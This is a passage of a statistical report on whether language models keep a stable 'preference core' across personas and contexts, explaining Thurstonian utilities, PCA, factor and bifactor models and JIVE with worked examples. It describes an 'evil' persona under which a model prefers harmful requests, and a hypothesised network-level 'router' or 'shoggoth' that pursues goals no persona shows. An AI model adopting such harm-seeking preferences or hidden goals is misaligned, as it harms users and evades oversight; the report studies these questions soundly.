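# Is there a stable core to a language model's preferences? Estimating a shared latent factor across prompts, personas and languages

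## What is a preference core, and what data could reveal one?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it first on a vast body of text, then on conversations so that it answers as a helpful assistant. When researchers ask the trained model to choose between two tasks or two states of the world, it reliably chooses some options over others. This report calls such a regularity in choices or ratings a *preference*, without making any claim about whether the model has experiences. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on psychological testing of models, uses "construct" in the same restricted way, for systematic patterns of response.

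The regularities change with circumstances. An *item* is one question, statement or option that a model responds to. The *context* is everything around the item that can vary while the item stays the same, including the wording of the prompt, the language and the persona. A *persona* is a character that a prompt or further training has the model adopt, and the default character is "the Assistant". A *preference core* is the part of one model's preferences that stays the same in every context considered. Whether models have one, and how to tell, are both statistical and psychological questions.

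In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. With no persona, its favourite tasks included writing a comic story set in the television series *Outlander*, and its least preferred included requests for help with bribery and fake health claims. Under a prompt describing a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, a physics problem about colliding steel balls came near the top and a scene for a romantic comedy came near the bottom. Under a prompt describing a man who enjoys cruelty, naming three types of renewable energy was one of the least preferred tasks.

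If the mathematician kept the Assistant's aversion to harmful requests and changed only its taste in fiction, the two personas share a core, though a thin one. If the cruel persona still sorted tasks by how harmful they are but preferred the more harmful ones, there is a *shared axis*, a dimension along which all contexts can be placed. There is no core in that case, because a core has to keep its direction as well as its content. Someone who knows only that a model sorts tasks by harm in every persona cannot predict whether the next persona will prefer harmful or harmless tasks. It may also be that nothing about the tasks carried over, only a habit such as choosing whichever option has the label "A".

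### Turning answers into utilities

The simplest data are ratings of agreement with questionnaire statements, such as "I worry about things", often on a scale from 1 to 5. Good questionnaires include reverse-keyed items ("I keep my cool"), on which a high rating counts against the trait, and the scorer reverses those ratings before averaging. Ratings need only one question per item, but they are vulnerable to response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

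The alternative is forced choice, in which the prompt describes two options, A and B, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. Researchers give the model each pair several times, swapping the order of the options, and record how often it chooses each one. If it chooses an option seven times in ten, the estimated probability of choosing that option is 0.7.

The Thurstonian model, which goes back to L. L. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment, turns these proportions into a *utility* for each option, a number fitted so that differences between numbers predict choices. It assumes that an option has no single fixed worth. At each comparison its worth is a fresh draw from a bell curve:

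$$U(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \sigma^2(x)\big)$$

The mean $\mu(x)$ is the number that most studies report as the option's utility, and the variance $\sigma^2(x)$ measures how much its worth wobbles from one comparison to the next. The language model picks $x$ over $y$ whenever the draw for $x$ comes out higher. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$, and its variance, written $s^2$, is the sum $\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$. The chance that this difference is above zero is

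$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Take three options with means 2, 1 and 0 and a variance of one half each. The first beats the second with probability $\Phi(1)$, about 84%, and the second beats the third equally often. The first must then beat the third with probability $\Phi(2)$, about 98%, whether or not anyone has asked about that pair.

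A good fit is informative because the Thurstonian model can fail to fit. Five hundred options form 124,750 pairs, and the model has to fit the choices across all of them with 500 means and 500 variances. If a language model usually chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, no set of means will reproduce its choices.

Choices do not determine the zero point or the unit of the utility scale. Adding 10 to every mean leaves the differences unchanged. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the probabilities stay the same. A gap of 3 in one context and a gap of 1.5 in another, from two separate fits, may therefore describe identical behaviour. This is why Gilg and colleagues standardise within each persona before comparing topics, by subtracting the persona's average utility and dividing by its standard deviation.

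Standardising stretches a context in which the model chose almost at random to the same spread as one in which it chose decisively, which amplifies the noise. No permissible rescaling can reverse a ranking, however, because the scale factor must be positive. If a persona's utilities run opposite to the Assistant's, the reversal was therefore already in the choices.

### What coherent utilities establish

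Most later work builds on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Center for AI Safety. The team wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and made 23 chat models choose between pairs of them. Asking about every pair would have taken too many queries, so an algorithm fitted provisional utilities and then picked new pairs whose estimated mean utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

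Larger models chose more decisively and consistently. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triads were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted test choices more accurately for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

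Later studies have also found coherent preferences. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to choose between the scenarios in all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times per pair. Of the sampled triads, 99.78% were free of cycles, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79% of the observed preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 fits, one for each combination of model and subject area, all with more than 85% accuracy on held-out pairs.

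But coherence is a weak requirement. A program that always chose the longer description would produce no cycles and fit a utility function perfectly. A cruel persona with a fixed ranking would pass the same tests as the Assistant. Held-out pairs usually come from the same context as the pairs used for fitting, so predicting them doesn't test whether preferences hold across contexts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which infers utilities from the scores a model assigns to the labels on a menu, distinguishes high transitivity, which shows coherence about economic content, from invariance to economically irrelevant features.

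Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed with context. They refitted them in seven languages, with typing errors and odd punctuation, with rephrased questions, with other option labels, and with the question buried in software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all of these changes, so the ranking stayed largely the same. Changing the persona could alter it much more. When the team had a Llama model answer as various US politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The robustness checks cover only two models from one company, so the pattern should be tested more widely.

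When two options are nearly tied, some models pick "A" in both orders, or "B" in both. Mazeika and colleagues average over the orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and they find that a utility model fits the averaged data much better. They interpret the habit as a learned way of signalling indifference. But we would also expect a better fit if the models simply favoured one position whenever their preference was weak, because averaging cancels that bias too. Averaging is sound under both explanations, so the better fit doesn't show which one is right.

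A more serious challenge is that a model's stated preferences can depend on the question format. Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to calculate "exchange rates" between lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of countries from the same set, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time for every pair.

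That result does not show that the forced choices were random. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates, and a neutral answer about the worth of human lives could itself reflect *social desirability*, the tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good. The result does show how a weak preference can look like a strong one. The exchange rates rest on curves of the form $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ for $N$ lives. If two countries' curves share the slope $a$, a rate of ten to one requires a utility gap of only $2.3a$, which is tiny when the curves are flat.

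Khan and colleagues also found format effects in other tasks. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the reply should be a number or the full text. The resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a simulated hiring task, comparing two cover letters and rating each one separately gave reliably different results on three of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues conclude that model outputs are largely "constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". If taken literally, that conclusion would be hard to reconcile with the high correlations across languages and labels in Mazeika and colleagues' data, but those correlations all come from forced choices between two options. Answer format is part of the context, so a study that never varies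 it cannot distinguish a core from an effect of the format.

### An array of models, contexts and items

The data that could reveal a core form a three-way array, in which each cell $x_{mci}$ holds the response of model $m$ in context $c$ to item $i$. The response is a rating, or a utility standardised within that model and context. Looking for a core requires fixing the model and varying the context. Comparing models within a fixed context can instead reveal a *between-model factor*, a dimension on which models differ from one another. Such a factor provides little evidence about a core, because preferences that all models share don't contribute to it. If every model prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike, that preference adds nothing to the differences between them, however strong it is.

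That leaves a table with one row per context and one column per item. The simplest model of it has a single factor:

$$x_{ci} = s_c\,\ell_i + e_{ci}$$

A *factor* is an unobserved dimension that makes many responses rise and fall together. The *factor score* $s_c$ is the position on that dimension of the respondent, here the model in context $c$. The *loading* $\ell_i$ is the strength and sign with which item $i$ depends on the factor, and the *residual* $e_{ci}$ is whatever the factor leaves unexplained. (An analyst can also turn the table on its side, so that the contexts have the loadings.)

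Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factor runs from harmful to harmless tasks and that a request for a threatening letter has a loading of −1.5. The factor then predicts that the letter has a utility of −1.5 for the Assistant, whose score is 1, and +1.2 for a cruel persona, whose score is −0.8. If the factor predicts a utility of 0.3 for the mathematician on a competition problem and the observed value is 1.4, the residual of 1.1 is the part of the preference specific to the mathematician. A core requires scores with the same sign in every context, so the opposite signs of the Assistant and the cruel persona would indicate a shared axis rather than a core.

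The claim that a model has a stable core can mean any of three things. The first is that one component explains much of the variance. This share needs a benchmark, because the largest component of a standardised table with seven contexts explains at least a seventh of the variance even when the contexts have nothing in common. The second is that the core is *identifiable*, meaning that the data single it out from rival descriptions. With two or more factors, the data don't do this by default, because infinitely many sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well, a problem known as rotational indeterminacy. The third is that a core estimated from some contexts predicts choices in a *held-out context*, one not used in the estimate. A large, well-identified component can still fail to predict these choices, for instance when a new persona has a score of the opposite sign.

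### Three views of what the array contains

Mazeika and colleagues hold that the regularities are a real value system and that models do more than repeat opinions from their training data. In their conclusion they refer to "genuine internal utilities". If they are right, one component should dominate the table and keep its sign as the context changes. They have good evidence that this holds across wordings and languages, but the politicians they had models simulate are the obvious difficulty.

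Others attribute preferences to the persona. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe a language model as something like an author who has learned to simulate many characters, and say that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to ascribe goals or values to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the character. If so, preferences should remain stable when a prompt is reworded without changing the character, and change when the character changes.

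They are unsure how complete this account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien agent that plays every persona. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals of its own. Between these is a "router", a simple mechanism that selects personas and may in doing so pursue a goal that none of them has. If a shoggoth's own preferences affected how it played the personas, those preferences would form a core beneath all of them. If the network is like an operating system, the only shared preferences would be those the characters happen to have in common.

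In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides the model's next task. Heads means a probability exercise, and tails means a script to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The tilt towards the preferred task recurred across 50 variants, while the network from before the assistant training stayed near even odds. So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This is some evidence that these preferences persist across contexts, but the Assistant was still about to reply, and the experiment didn't include a rival persona.

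The most sceptical view is that the test itself produces the apparent profile. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a battery of personality and risk instruments and concluded that the resulting profiles are "not properties of the models themselves". If they are right, the components of the array should depend on the answer scale, the option labels and the proportion of reverse-keyed items, and a profile should change when the experimenter selects different items. Their main evidence concerns differences between models, and a preference shared by all 56 would not contribute to those differences. Balancing the order of options in pairwise choices also cancels the simplest form of the bias they describe, so their argument is stronger against questionnaire scores than against utilities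 fitted to such choices.

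## How do factor and low-rank methods extract a shared component?

Factor and low-rank methods look for a few patterns that reproduce most of a table of data. The meaning of those patterns depends on what the analyst puts in the rows. In 1946 the psychologist Raymond Cattell described psychological data as a box whose three dimensions are persons, tests and occasions. *Personality structure and measurement* (Revelle, 2009) describes the ways to slice this box. Correlating tests across many persons shows how people differ, while correlating tests across many occasions for one person shows how that person varies over time.

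The two slices can give different answers. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults do nine tasks of speed and memory on about 100 days each. Across people, a general factor links performance on all such tasks, so people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. Across a single person's days, that factor was much less prominent, and the pattern of correlations varied from person to person. This is not very surprising, since people differ in their genes and schooling, which don't change from day to day.

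For language models, models take the place of persons and contexts take the place of occasions. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) analysed a table of 50 models by 45 questionnaires. Because each row is a model, their leading component, which explains 47.1% of the variance, describes differences between models. Looking for a core requires a table whose rows are contexts of a single model. The utilities that Gilg and colleagues fitted for each persona could fill such a table.

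### Three contexts, four tasks

Suppose a model has the following invented utilities as the Assistant, as a mathematician and as the cruel persona, which Gilg and colleagues call "evil".

| Context | Proof | Story | Summary | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (default) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Mathematician | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Evil | −1 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| *Average* | *1* | *0.67* | *−1* | *−0.67* |

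Each context's utilities already average zero. The squares in each row add up to 14, so the total across the three contexts is 42.

A *singular value decomposition* writes a table as a sum of layers. Each layer is the product of one number per context and one number per task, and the first layer comes as close to the whole table as any single layer can. To find it, multiply the rows together in pairs. The Assistant and the mathematician give 1×3 + 2×0 + 0×(−1) + (−3)×(−2) = 9. Doing this for every pair gives

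$$XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 9 & -10 \\ 9 & 14 & -7 \\ -10 & -7 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, about 31.4, is the sum of squares that the first layer captures. This is 75% of the total, which is 42. The other two layers account for 17% and 8%.

The first layer has weights of 0.61 for the Assistant, 0.55 for the mathematician and −0.57 for the evil persona. Its task weights are 0.50 for the proof, 0.22 for the story, 0.11 for the summary and −0.83 for the harmful request. The predicted utility is the context weight times the task weight times 5.60 (the square root of 31.4). For the harmful request, it is about −2.8 for the Assistant and +2.7 for the evil persona, close to the true values of −3 and +3.

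So one component explains three quarters of the table, and it does so by having the evil persona want roughly the reverse of what the Assistant wants. An analyst who reported only the 75% would give readers entirely the wrong idea. **A strong shared axis is not a shared preference.**

What about a core? The simplest version is additive:

$$x_{ci} = m_i + d_{ci}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average utility of task $i$ over the contexts, and $d_{ci}$ is the deviation of context $c$ from that average. The average profile is (1, 0.67, −1, −0.67). Its squares add up to 2.89, and it appears in three rows, so it accounts for 8.67 of the total sum of squares of 42, or about 21%. Even this overstates what the contexts share, because the average of three uncorrelated profiles of equal size would still account for a third of the sum of squares. The share is lower here because the contexts partly cancel. The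 average also ranks the summary below the harmful request, which is true only of the evil persona.

However, all three contexts rank both the proof and the story above the summary. This is a thin preference core, and the 75% component misses it. The component gives the summary a weight near zero, and when it reverses the axis for the evil persona, it wrongly predicts that this persona would rather write the summary than the proof or the story.

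The example exaggerates how much the evil persona reverses the Assistant's preferences. Its Assistant and evil utilities correlate at −0.71, whereas Gilg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.146 in Gemma-3-27B, which is closer to no relationship than to a full reversal.

It helps to check a component's weights before calling it a consensus. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines the weights for scores that language models from seven providers gave to the same texts. For sentiment, the first component explained 85% of the variation, and its weights ranged from 0.36 to 0.39, close to the 0.38 that perfectly equal weighting would give. Other constructs had more uneven weights, so their first components mostly reflected particular providers. In the three-context example, the weights have sizes of 0.61, 0.55 and 0.57, all close to the equal weight of 0.58, but one is negative, so the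 component is not a consensus.

### Ordinary PCA subtracts the core

Principal component analysis (PCA) creates new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016). Because variance is measured around a mean, PCA first subtracts the mean of every column, a step that most software performs automatically but the calculation above skipped. If the rows are contexts and the columns are tasks, those column means are the average profile. PCA therefore removes the additive core before it computes any components, and the components describe only how the contexts differ.

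Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, examine what changes when an analyst leaves this step out. For a table $X$ with $n$ rows, mean row $\bar{x}$ and centred version $\bar{X}$,

$$X^\top X = \bar{X}^\top \bar{X} + n\,\bar{x}\bar{x}^\top$$

In the example, this splits the total of 42 into 33.33 for differences between contexts and 8.67 for the average. Ordinary PCA analyses only the differences, and its first component explains 85% of the 33.33. On that component, the Assistant scores 2.4, the mathematician 1.9 and the evil persona −4.3.

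If all three contexts had identical utilities, they would share a perfect core, but the centred table would contain only zeros and PCA would find no variance to explain. Centring also makes the signs of the scores useless for judging whether contexts agree. The centred scores on each component add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one context must have a negative score, even when every context likes and dislikes the same tasks.

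Skipping the centring doesn't guarantee that the first component is the core either. Kim and You show that the first component of an uncentred table matches the mean only under certain conditions, although people often assume it always does. One such condition is that the mean is large enough relative to the spread around it. In the example, the cosine between the task weights and the average profile is 0.64, where 1 means they point the same way. An analyst looking for a core should therefore calculate the average separately and check how each context relates to it.

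Transposing the table also changes what centring does. With tasks in the rows and contexts in the columns, PCA subtracts each context's average over the tasks, which is already zero here. Centring therefore leaves the core in the data, and the same command returns the 75% component.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) is a real example of centring over contexts, although it analyses activations (the numbers inside the network) rather than utilities. The study computed one vector for each of several hundred roles that a model played, subtracted the mean vector across roles, and ran PCA. Explaining 70% of the variance took between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model. This procedure suits the study's aim, which was to find the main ways in which personas vary. But subtracting the mean removed whatever all the roles have in common, so the number of components gives no information about the size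 of a core.

### What counts as noise

PCA summarises the whole table, noise included. Factor analysis starts from a model of how the data arose:

$$x = \Lambda f + e$$

This extends the single-factor model to any number of factors. With contexts as the variables, $x$ lists one task's standardised utilities in all the contexts, $f$ holds the task's factor scores, and $\Lambda$ holds the contexts' loadings. The residuals $e$ include both random error and preferences peculiar to one context. The usual assumptions are that $e$ is unrelated to $f$ and that the errors of different contexts are unrelated to each other. If the factors are also uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the correlations between contexts must have the form

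$$R = \Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi$$

where $\Psi$ is diagonal: it has one noise variance per context and zeros everywhere else. *Exploratory factor analysis* (EFA) estimates $\Lambda$ and $\Psi$ without restrictions on which context loads on which factor. As *A unified framework of principal component analysis and factor analysis* (2024) notes, a probabilistic version of PCA is the special case in which all the noise variances are equal. That seems a poor assumption for personas, since a model may choose decisively in one and almost at random in another.

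The Personality Project's textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* shows how much the noise term matters. It builds correlations among six variables from a single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so that the first two variables correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Factor analysis recovers the loadings exactly and attributes 45% of the variance to the factor. PCA gives higher loadings of 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50 for all but the first variable, and attributes 52% of the variance to its first component. PCA inflates the share because it also fits the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, which include each variable's unique variance. The inflation shrinks as the number of variables grows, but it is substantial with fewer than five to ten variables per component, and a study with seven personas is in that range.

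The three-context example shows the same effect. Its correlations are 0.64, −0.71 and −0.50. Loadings of 0.96 for the Assistant, 0.67 for the mathematician and −0.75 for the evil persona reproduce all three, and the average of their squares is 64%, compared with 75% for PCA. The evil persona's loading is still negative, so a better treatment of noise doesn't turn the axis into a core. The perfect fit isn't evidence for the one-factor model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three correlations whose product is positive. An analyst needs at least four contexts to test the model meaningfully.

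The assumption of unrelated errors is probably the weakest part of this approach. Suppose two contexts use the same option labels and the model tends to choose "A". Unless the researchers balance the order of the options, this tendency affects both sets of utilities in the same way. The errors then correlate, and factor analysis will include the tendency in the shared component.

### Building the core into the model

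In *confirmatory factor analysis* (CFA), the analyst chooses a structure in advance, by fixing some loadings at zero or forcing some to be equal, and then tests how well it reproduces the correlations. The Personality Project simulated four tests of one trait for 1,000 respondents, with true loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A one-factor model with free loadings fitted almost perfectly (chi-squared, a measure of misfit, was 0.46 on 2 degrees of freedom). Forcing the loadings to be equal raised chi-squared to 56.1 on 5 degrees of freedom, so the test correctly rejected equal loadings.

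The same comparison could test for a strict preference core. The analyst would treat contexts as the variables and test whether a model with one equal, positive loading for every context fits about as well as a model with free loadings. Chi-squared grows with the number of observations, so with 6,000 tasks, even a trivial difference between two paraphrases might lead the analyst to reject equal loadings. I expect the estimated loadings, especially their signs, to be more informative than the test.

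A single factor also leaves no room for preferences that a few contexts share and others don't. The *bifactor model* adds them:

$$x_c = \lambda_c\, g + \gamma_c\, h_{k(c)} + e_c$$

Every context depends on the general factor $g$ and on a specific factor $h$ that it shares only with the other contexts in its group $k$. One group might hold five differently worded prompts for a mathematician persona, and another five for an evil persona. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets up this model for AI benchmarks, with a general ability factor and one specific factor per benchmark. The model requires all the factors to be uncorrelated, and the paper acknowledges that capabilities probably don't separate into uncorrelated factors.

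One way to obtain such a solution is the Schmid–Leiman transformation, which starts from correlated group factors. Suppose a variable loads 0.8 on its group factor, which in turn loads 0.9 on a general factor. The variable's general loading is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The group factor explained 0.64 (0.8²) of the variable's variance, and the general factor accounts for 0.52 (0.72²) of that. The square root of the remaining 0.12 is the specific loading, about 0.35. In the Personality Project's example with nine variables, the same calculation gives 2.29 units of variance for the general factor and 0.29, 0.40 and 0.40 for the three specific factors.

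This only works with several contexts per group. With one mathematician prompt, an analyst can't distinguish the mathematician's specific factor from noise. Default settings in exploratory software may also split a real core among several smaller factors. Analysts usually *rotate* factors to make them easier to interpret, and the popular varimax rotation was developed partly to avoid producing a general factor. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) says that standard exploratory methods do not apply to bifactor structures, and proposes a method that does.

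Another family of methods splits several tables at once into joint and individual parts. Lock, Hoadley and colleagues (2011), in *Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE) for integrated analysis*, write each table as

$$X_k = J_k + A_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $J_k$ comes from a few patterns common to all the tables, $A_k$ comes from a few patterns found only in table $k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is independent noise. The algorithm alternates. It holds the individual parts fixed and finds the best joint part for all the tables stacked together, then holds the joint part fixed and finds the best individual part for each table, and repeats until the answer settles. Requiring the joint patterns to be uncorrelated with the individual ones makes the split unique. *Angle-Based Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (2017) reaches an identifiable split by comparing the angles between the tables'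 patterns instead.

Lock and colleagues applied JIVE to 234 brain tumours, with one table for gene activity and another for microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes. Joint patterns explained 14% of the variation in gene activity and 23% of that in microRNA, while patterns specific to gene activity explained 58% of the variation in that table. Yet the known tumour subtypes showed up clearly in the joint part and hardly at all in the individual parts, so a shared component can be important even when it explains little of the variation. The exact percentages call for some caution. *Common and Distinct Components in Data Fusion* (2016) points out that JIVE's noise term can overlap with the joint and individual parts, so the variation can't be divided exactly among the three.

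For preferences, each context, such as a persona, would supply one table, with a column for each task and a row for each rewording of the prompt. JIVE would then separate patterns that recur across personas from those that recur only across rewordings of one persona's prompt. JIVE treats a pattern over tasks as "joint" if the tables share it, even if their loadings on it have opposite signs. If the Assistant and the evil persona rank tasks by harm in opposite orders, that would therefore count as joint variation. None of these methods requires the loadings to have the same sign in every context, so the analyst would have to add that constraint or check the signs.

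### How many factors, and from how many respondents?

The Personality Project's chapter lists eight procedures for choosing the number of factors and recommends comparing several of them. It least recommends keeping every component that explains more variance than a single variable, which is the default in many programs. This rule tends to return about a third as many factors as there are variables, regardless of the true number. Another procedure is to plot the components by size and look for a sudden drop. When *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for model values, the plot bent at "the fifth or sixth component", and the study kept five factors because they had high internal consistency.

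*Parallel analysis* replaces the eye with a comparison against shuffled data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) gives the steps:

1. Centre the table, then shuffle the entries of each column separately, which breaks the links between columns. Do this 19 times.
2. Compare the largest singular value of the real table with the largest singular values of the shuffled ones. Keep the first component if the real value beats all 19.
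3. Do the same for the second component, the third and so on, and stop at the first failure.

Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that under certain conditions parallel analysis finds the large components but misses smaller ones. Shuffling a column keeps its variance, so a very strong factor makes the shuffled tables noisier and weaker factors harder to detect. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists this sensitivity to large signals as a weakness of the method. A dominant harm axis could therefore hide a smaller preference that holds in every context, like the dislike of summaries in the example. And if contexts are the rows, parallel analysis cannot detect an additive core, because it centres the columns first.

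The method can also return too many factors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 240 rating items to 25 models, 30 times each. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, which Contreras attributes mostly to small effects of the method. He compared solutions with five to nine factors and settled on five.

Those 30 runs of each model show how noisy its answers are, but add no information about how models differ. Contreras therefore gave each of a model's 15 runs in a half of the data a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once and the effective sample was 25. Twenty-five models can support at most 24 components after centring, however many items they answer. The limit is tighter for a preference core estimated from seven personas, which allow at most seven components, or six after centring. Rerunning each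 persona does not raise that limit.

With so few respondents, analysts often rely on replication. They fit the factors separately in two halves of the data and compare the loadings $a_i$ and $b_i$ with *Tucker's congruence coefficient*:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two sets of loadings. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't subtract the average loading first, so two sets of positive loadings can have a fairly high congruence even when different items load most strongly in each. For example, loadings of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a congruence of 0.8. Proposed cut-offs for treating two factors as the same run from 0.80 to 0.95, and *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes them as mostly rules of thumb.

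Contreras's five factors had congruences of 0.957 or more between runs 1–15 and runs 16–30. Both halves contain the same 25 models, so the high values mainly show that the models answer consistently. Leaving out one developer's models at a time is a harder test. Congruence stayed high for most factors, but it fell to 0.611 for the verbosity factor without OpenAI's four models.

For a preference core, the halves should contain different contexts, and the analyst has to fix the factor's direction beforehand. Software assigns a factor's sign arbitrarily, so researchers routinely flip one factor to match another. In the three-context example, the average of the Assistant and the mathematician has a congruence of −0.67 with the evil persona. Flipping the sign would change this to 0.67 and wrongly suggest moderate agreement.

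## How much variance does a shared component explain across contexts?

Once an analyst has standardised the utilities in every context, the size of the additive core depends only on how strongly the contexts correlate. Write $z_{ci}$ for the standardised utility of task $i$ in context $c$, so that each of the $k$ contexts has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the tasks. The average profile is $m_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_c z_{ci}$. The variance of a sum is the total of all the entries in the covariance matrix. Here that matrix has $k$ ones on the diagonal and $k(k-1)$ other entries, which average $r$, the mean correlation between contexts. Dividing the total by $k^2$ gives

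$$\operatorname{Var}(m) = \frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k^2} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

For each task, the deviations from the average sum to zero, so the variance of the average and the mean variance of the deviations add up to 1. The formula therefore gives the share of the variance that the average profile explains. In the three-context example, $r$ is −0.19 and the formula gives 21%, as before.

This share shrinks as contexts are added, even if the model behaves no differently. With $r = 0.2$, it is 47% for three contexts, 31% for seven and 25% for sixteen, and it approaches 20% as the number of contexts grows. Reporting $r$ itself is usually better, since it estimates the share in a very large collection of similar contexts.

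The first principal component, computed with contexts as the variables and tasks as the rows, explains at least as much variance as the average profile, because PCA weights the contexts to maximize explained variance and equal weights are one possible weighting. The gap is wide when some contexts get negative weights, so a large first component gives only an upper limit on the size of the core.

### The choice of contexts

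Suppose that different wordings of the Assistant's prompt give utilities that correlate at 0.97, that wordings of an evil persona's prompt do the same, and that any Assistant wording correlates at −0.15 with any evil one. An analyst who samples ten contexts could then get any of these results:

| Contexts sampled | Mean correlation | Share explained by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Assistant | 0.97 | 97% |
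| 9 Assistant, 1 evil | 0.75 | 77% |
| 5 Assistant, 5 evil | 0.35 | 41% |

All three rows use the same model. The second row is the most misleading because the evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.15 with the average of the other nine contexts, even though 77% seems high enough to indicate a core.

The share of variance that a shared component explains depends on which contexts are sampled. It will be large across paraphrases of one prompt and small across opposed personas. The right sample depends on the question. A company that deploys a model under one system prompt may care only about paraphrases, but someone who wants to know what the model would still prefer under any instructions needs to include opposed personas.

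### Correcting for noise

Fitted utilities contain error, because they come from a limited number of choices. The *reliability* of a set of utilities, $\rho$, is the share of its variance that is not error. To estimate it, a researcher can fit the utilities twice in the same context, from separate sets of choices, and correlate the two fits. If the errors in contexts $a$ and $b$ are independent, the observed correlation is

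$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}$$

If two personas have a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their observed correlation would be only 0.38. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two reliabilities, recovers the true correlation. Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904.

Correcting a correlation for noise, by dividing it by the reliability, moves it away from zero without changing its sign. Noise can make a large core look small, but it can make a positive correlation look negative only by chance in a small sample. The correction fails if the contexts share errors, such as a bias toward answering "A" that wasn't counterbalanced. Shared errors raise the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

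Carefully fitted utilities seem to contain little noise. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), and the fits correlated above 0.99. The number of times they asked each question mattered more for GPT-4o.

### Seven personas in one model

The behavioural part of the study by Gilg and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on personas. They ran Gemma-3-27B under 16 conditions, 15 with a paragraph-long persona prompt and one with no persona prompt (the Assistant). They used the same 500 tasks in every condition and fitted separate utilities for each condition. Two principal components explained 52% of the variance. Only the evil persona's utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's.

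That 52% is well above the 12.5% that any two of 16 unrelated, standardised conditions would explain, so the personas' preferences have a simple structure. But the 52% isn't the size of a core. The study plots each persona as a point on the two components. If the personas were the rows of the table, centring removed the core before PCA, and if they were the columns, the core could be any size up to that of the first component.

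The correlations are more informative. Gilg and colleagues kept the Assistant and six personas and measured them again on 6,000 tasks. Besides the mathematician and the evil persona, the six were:

- a strategist who wants influence and control
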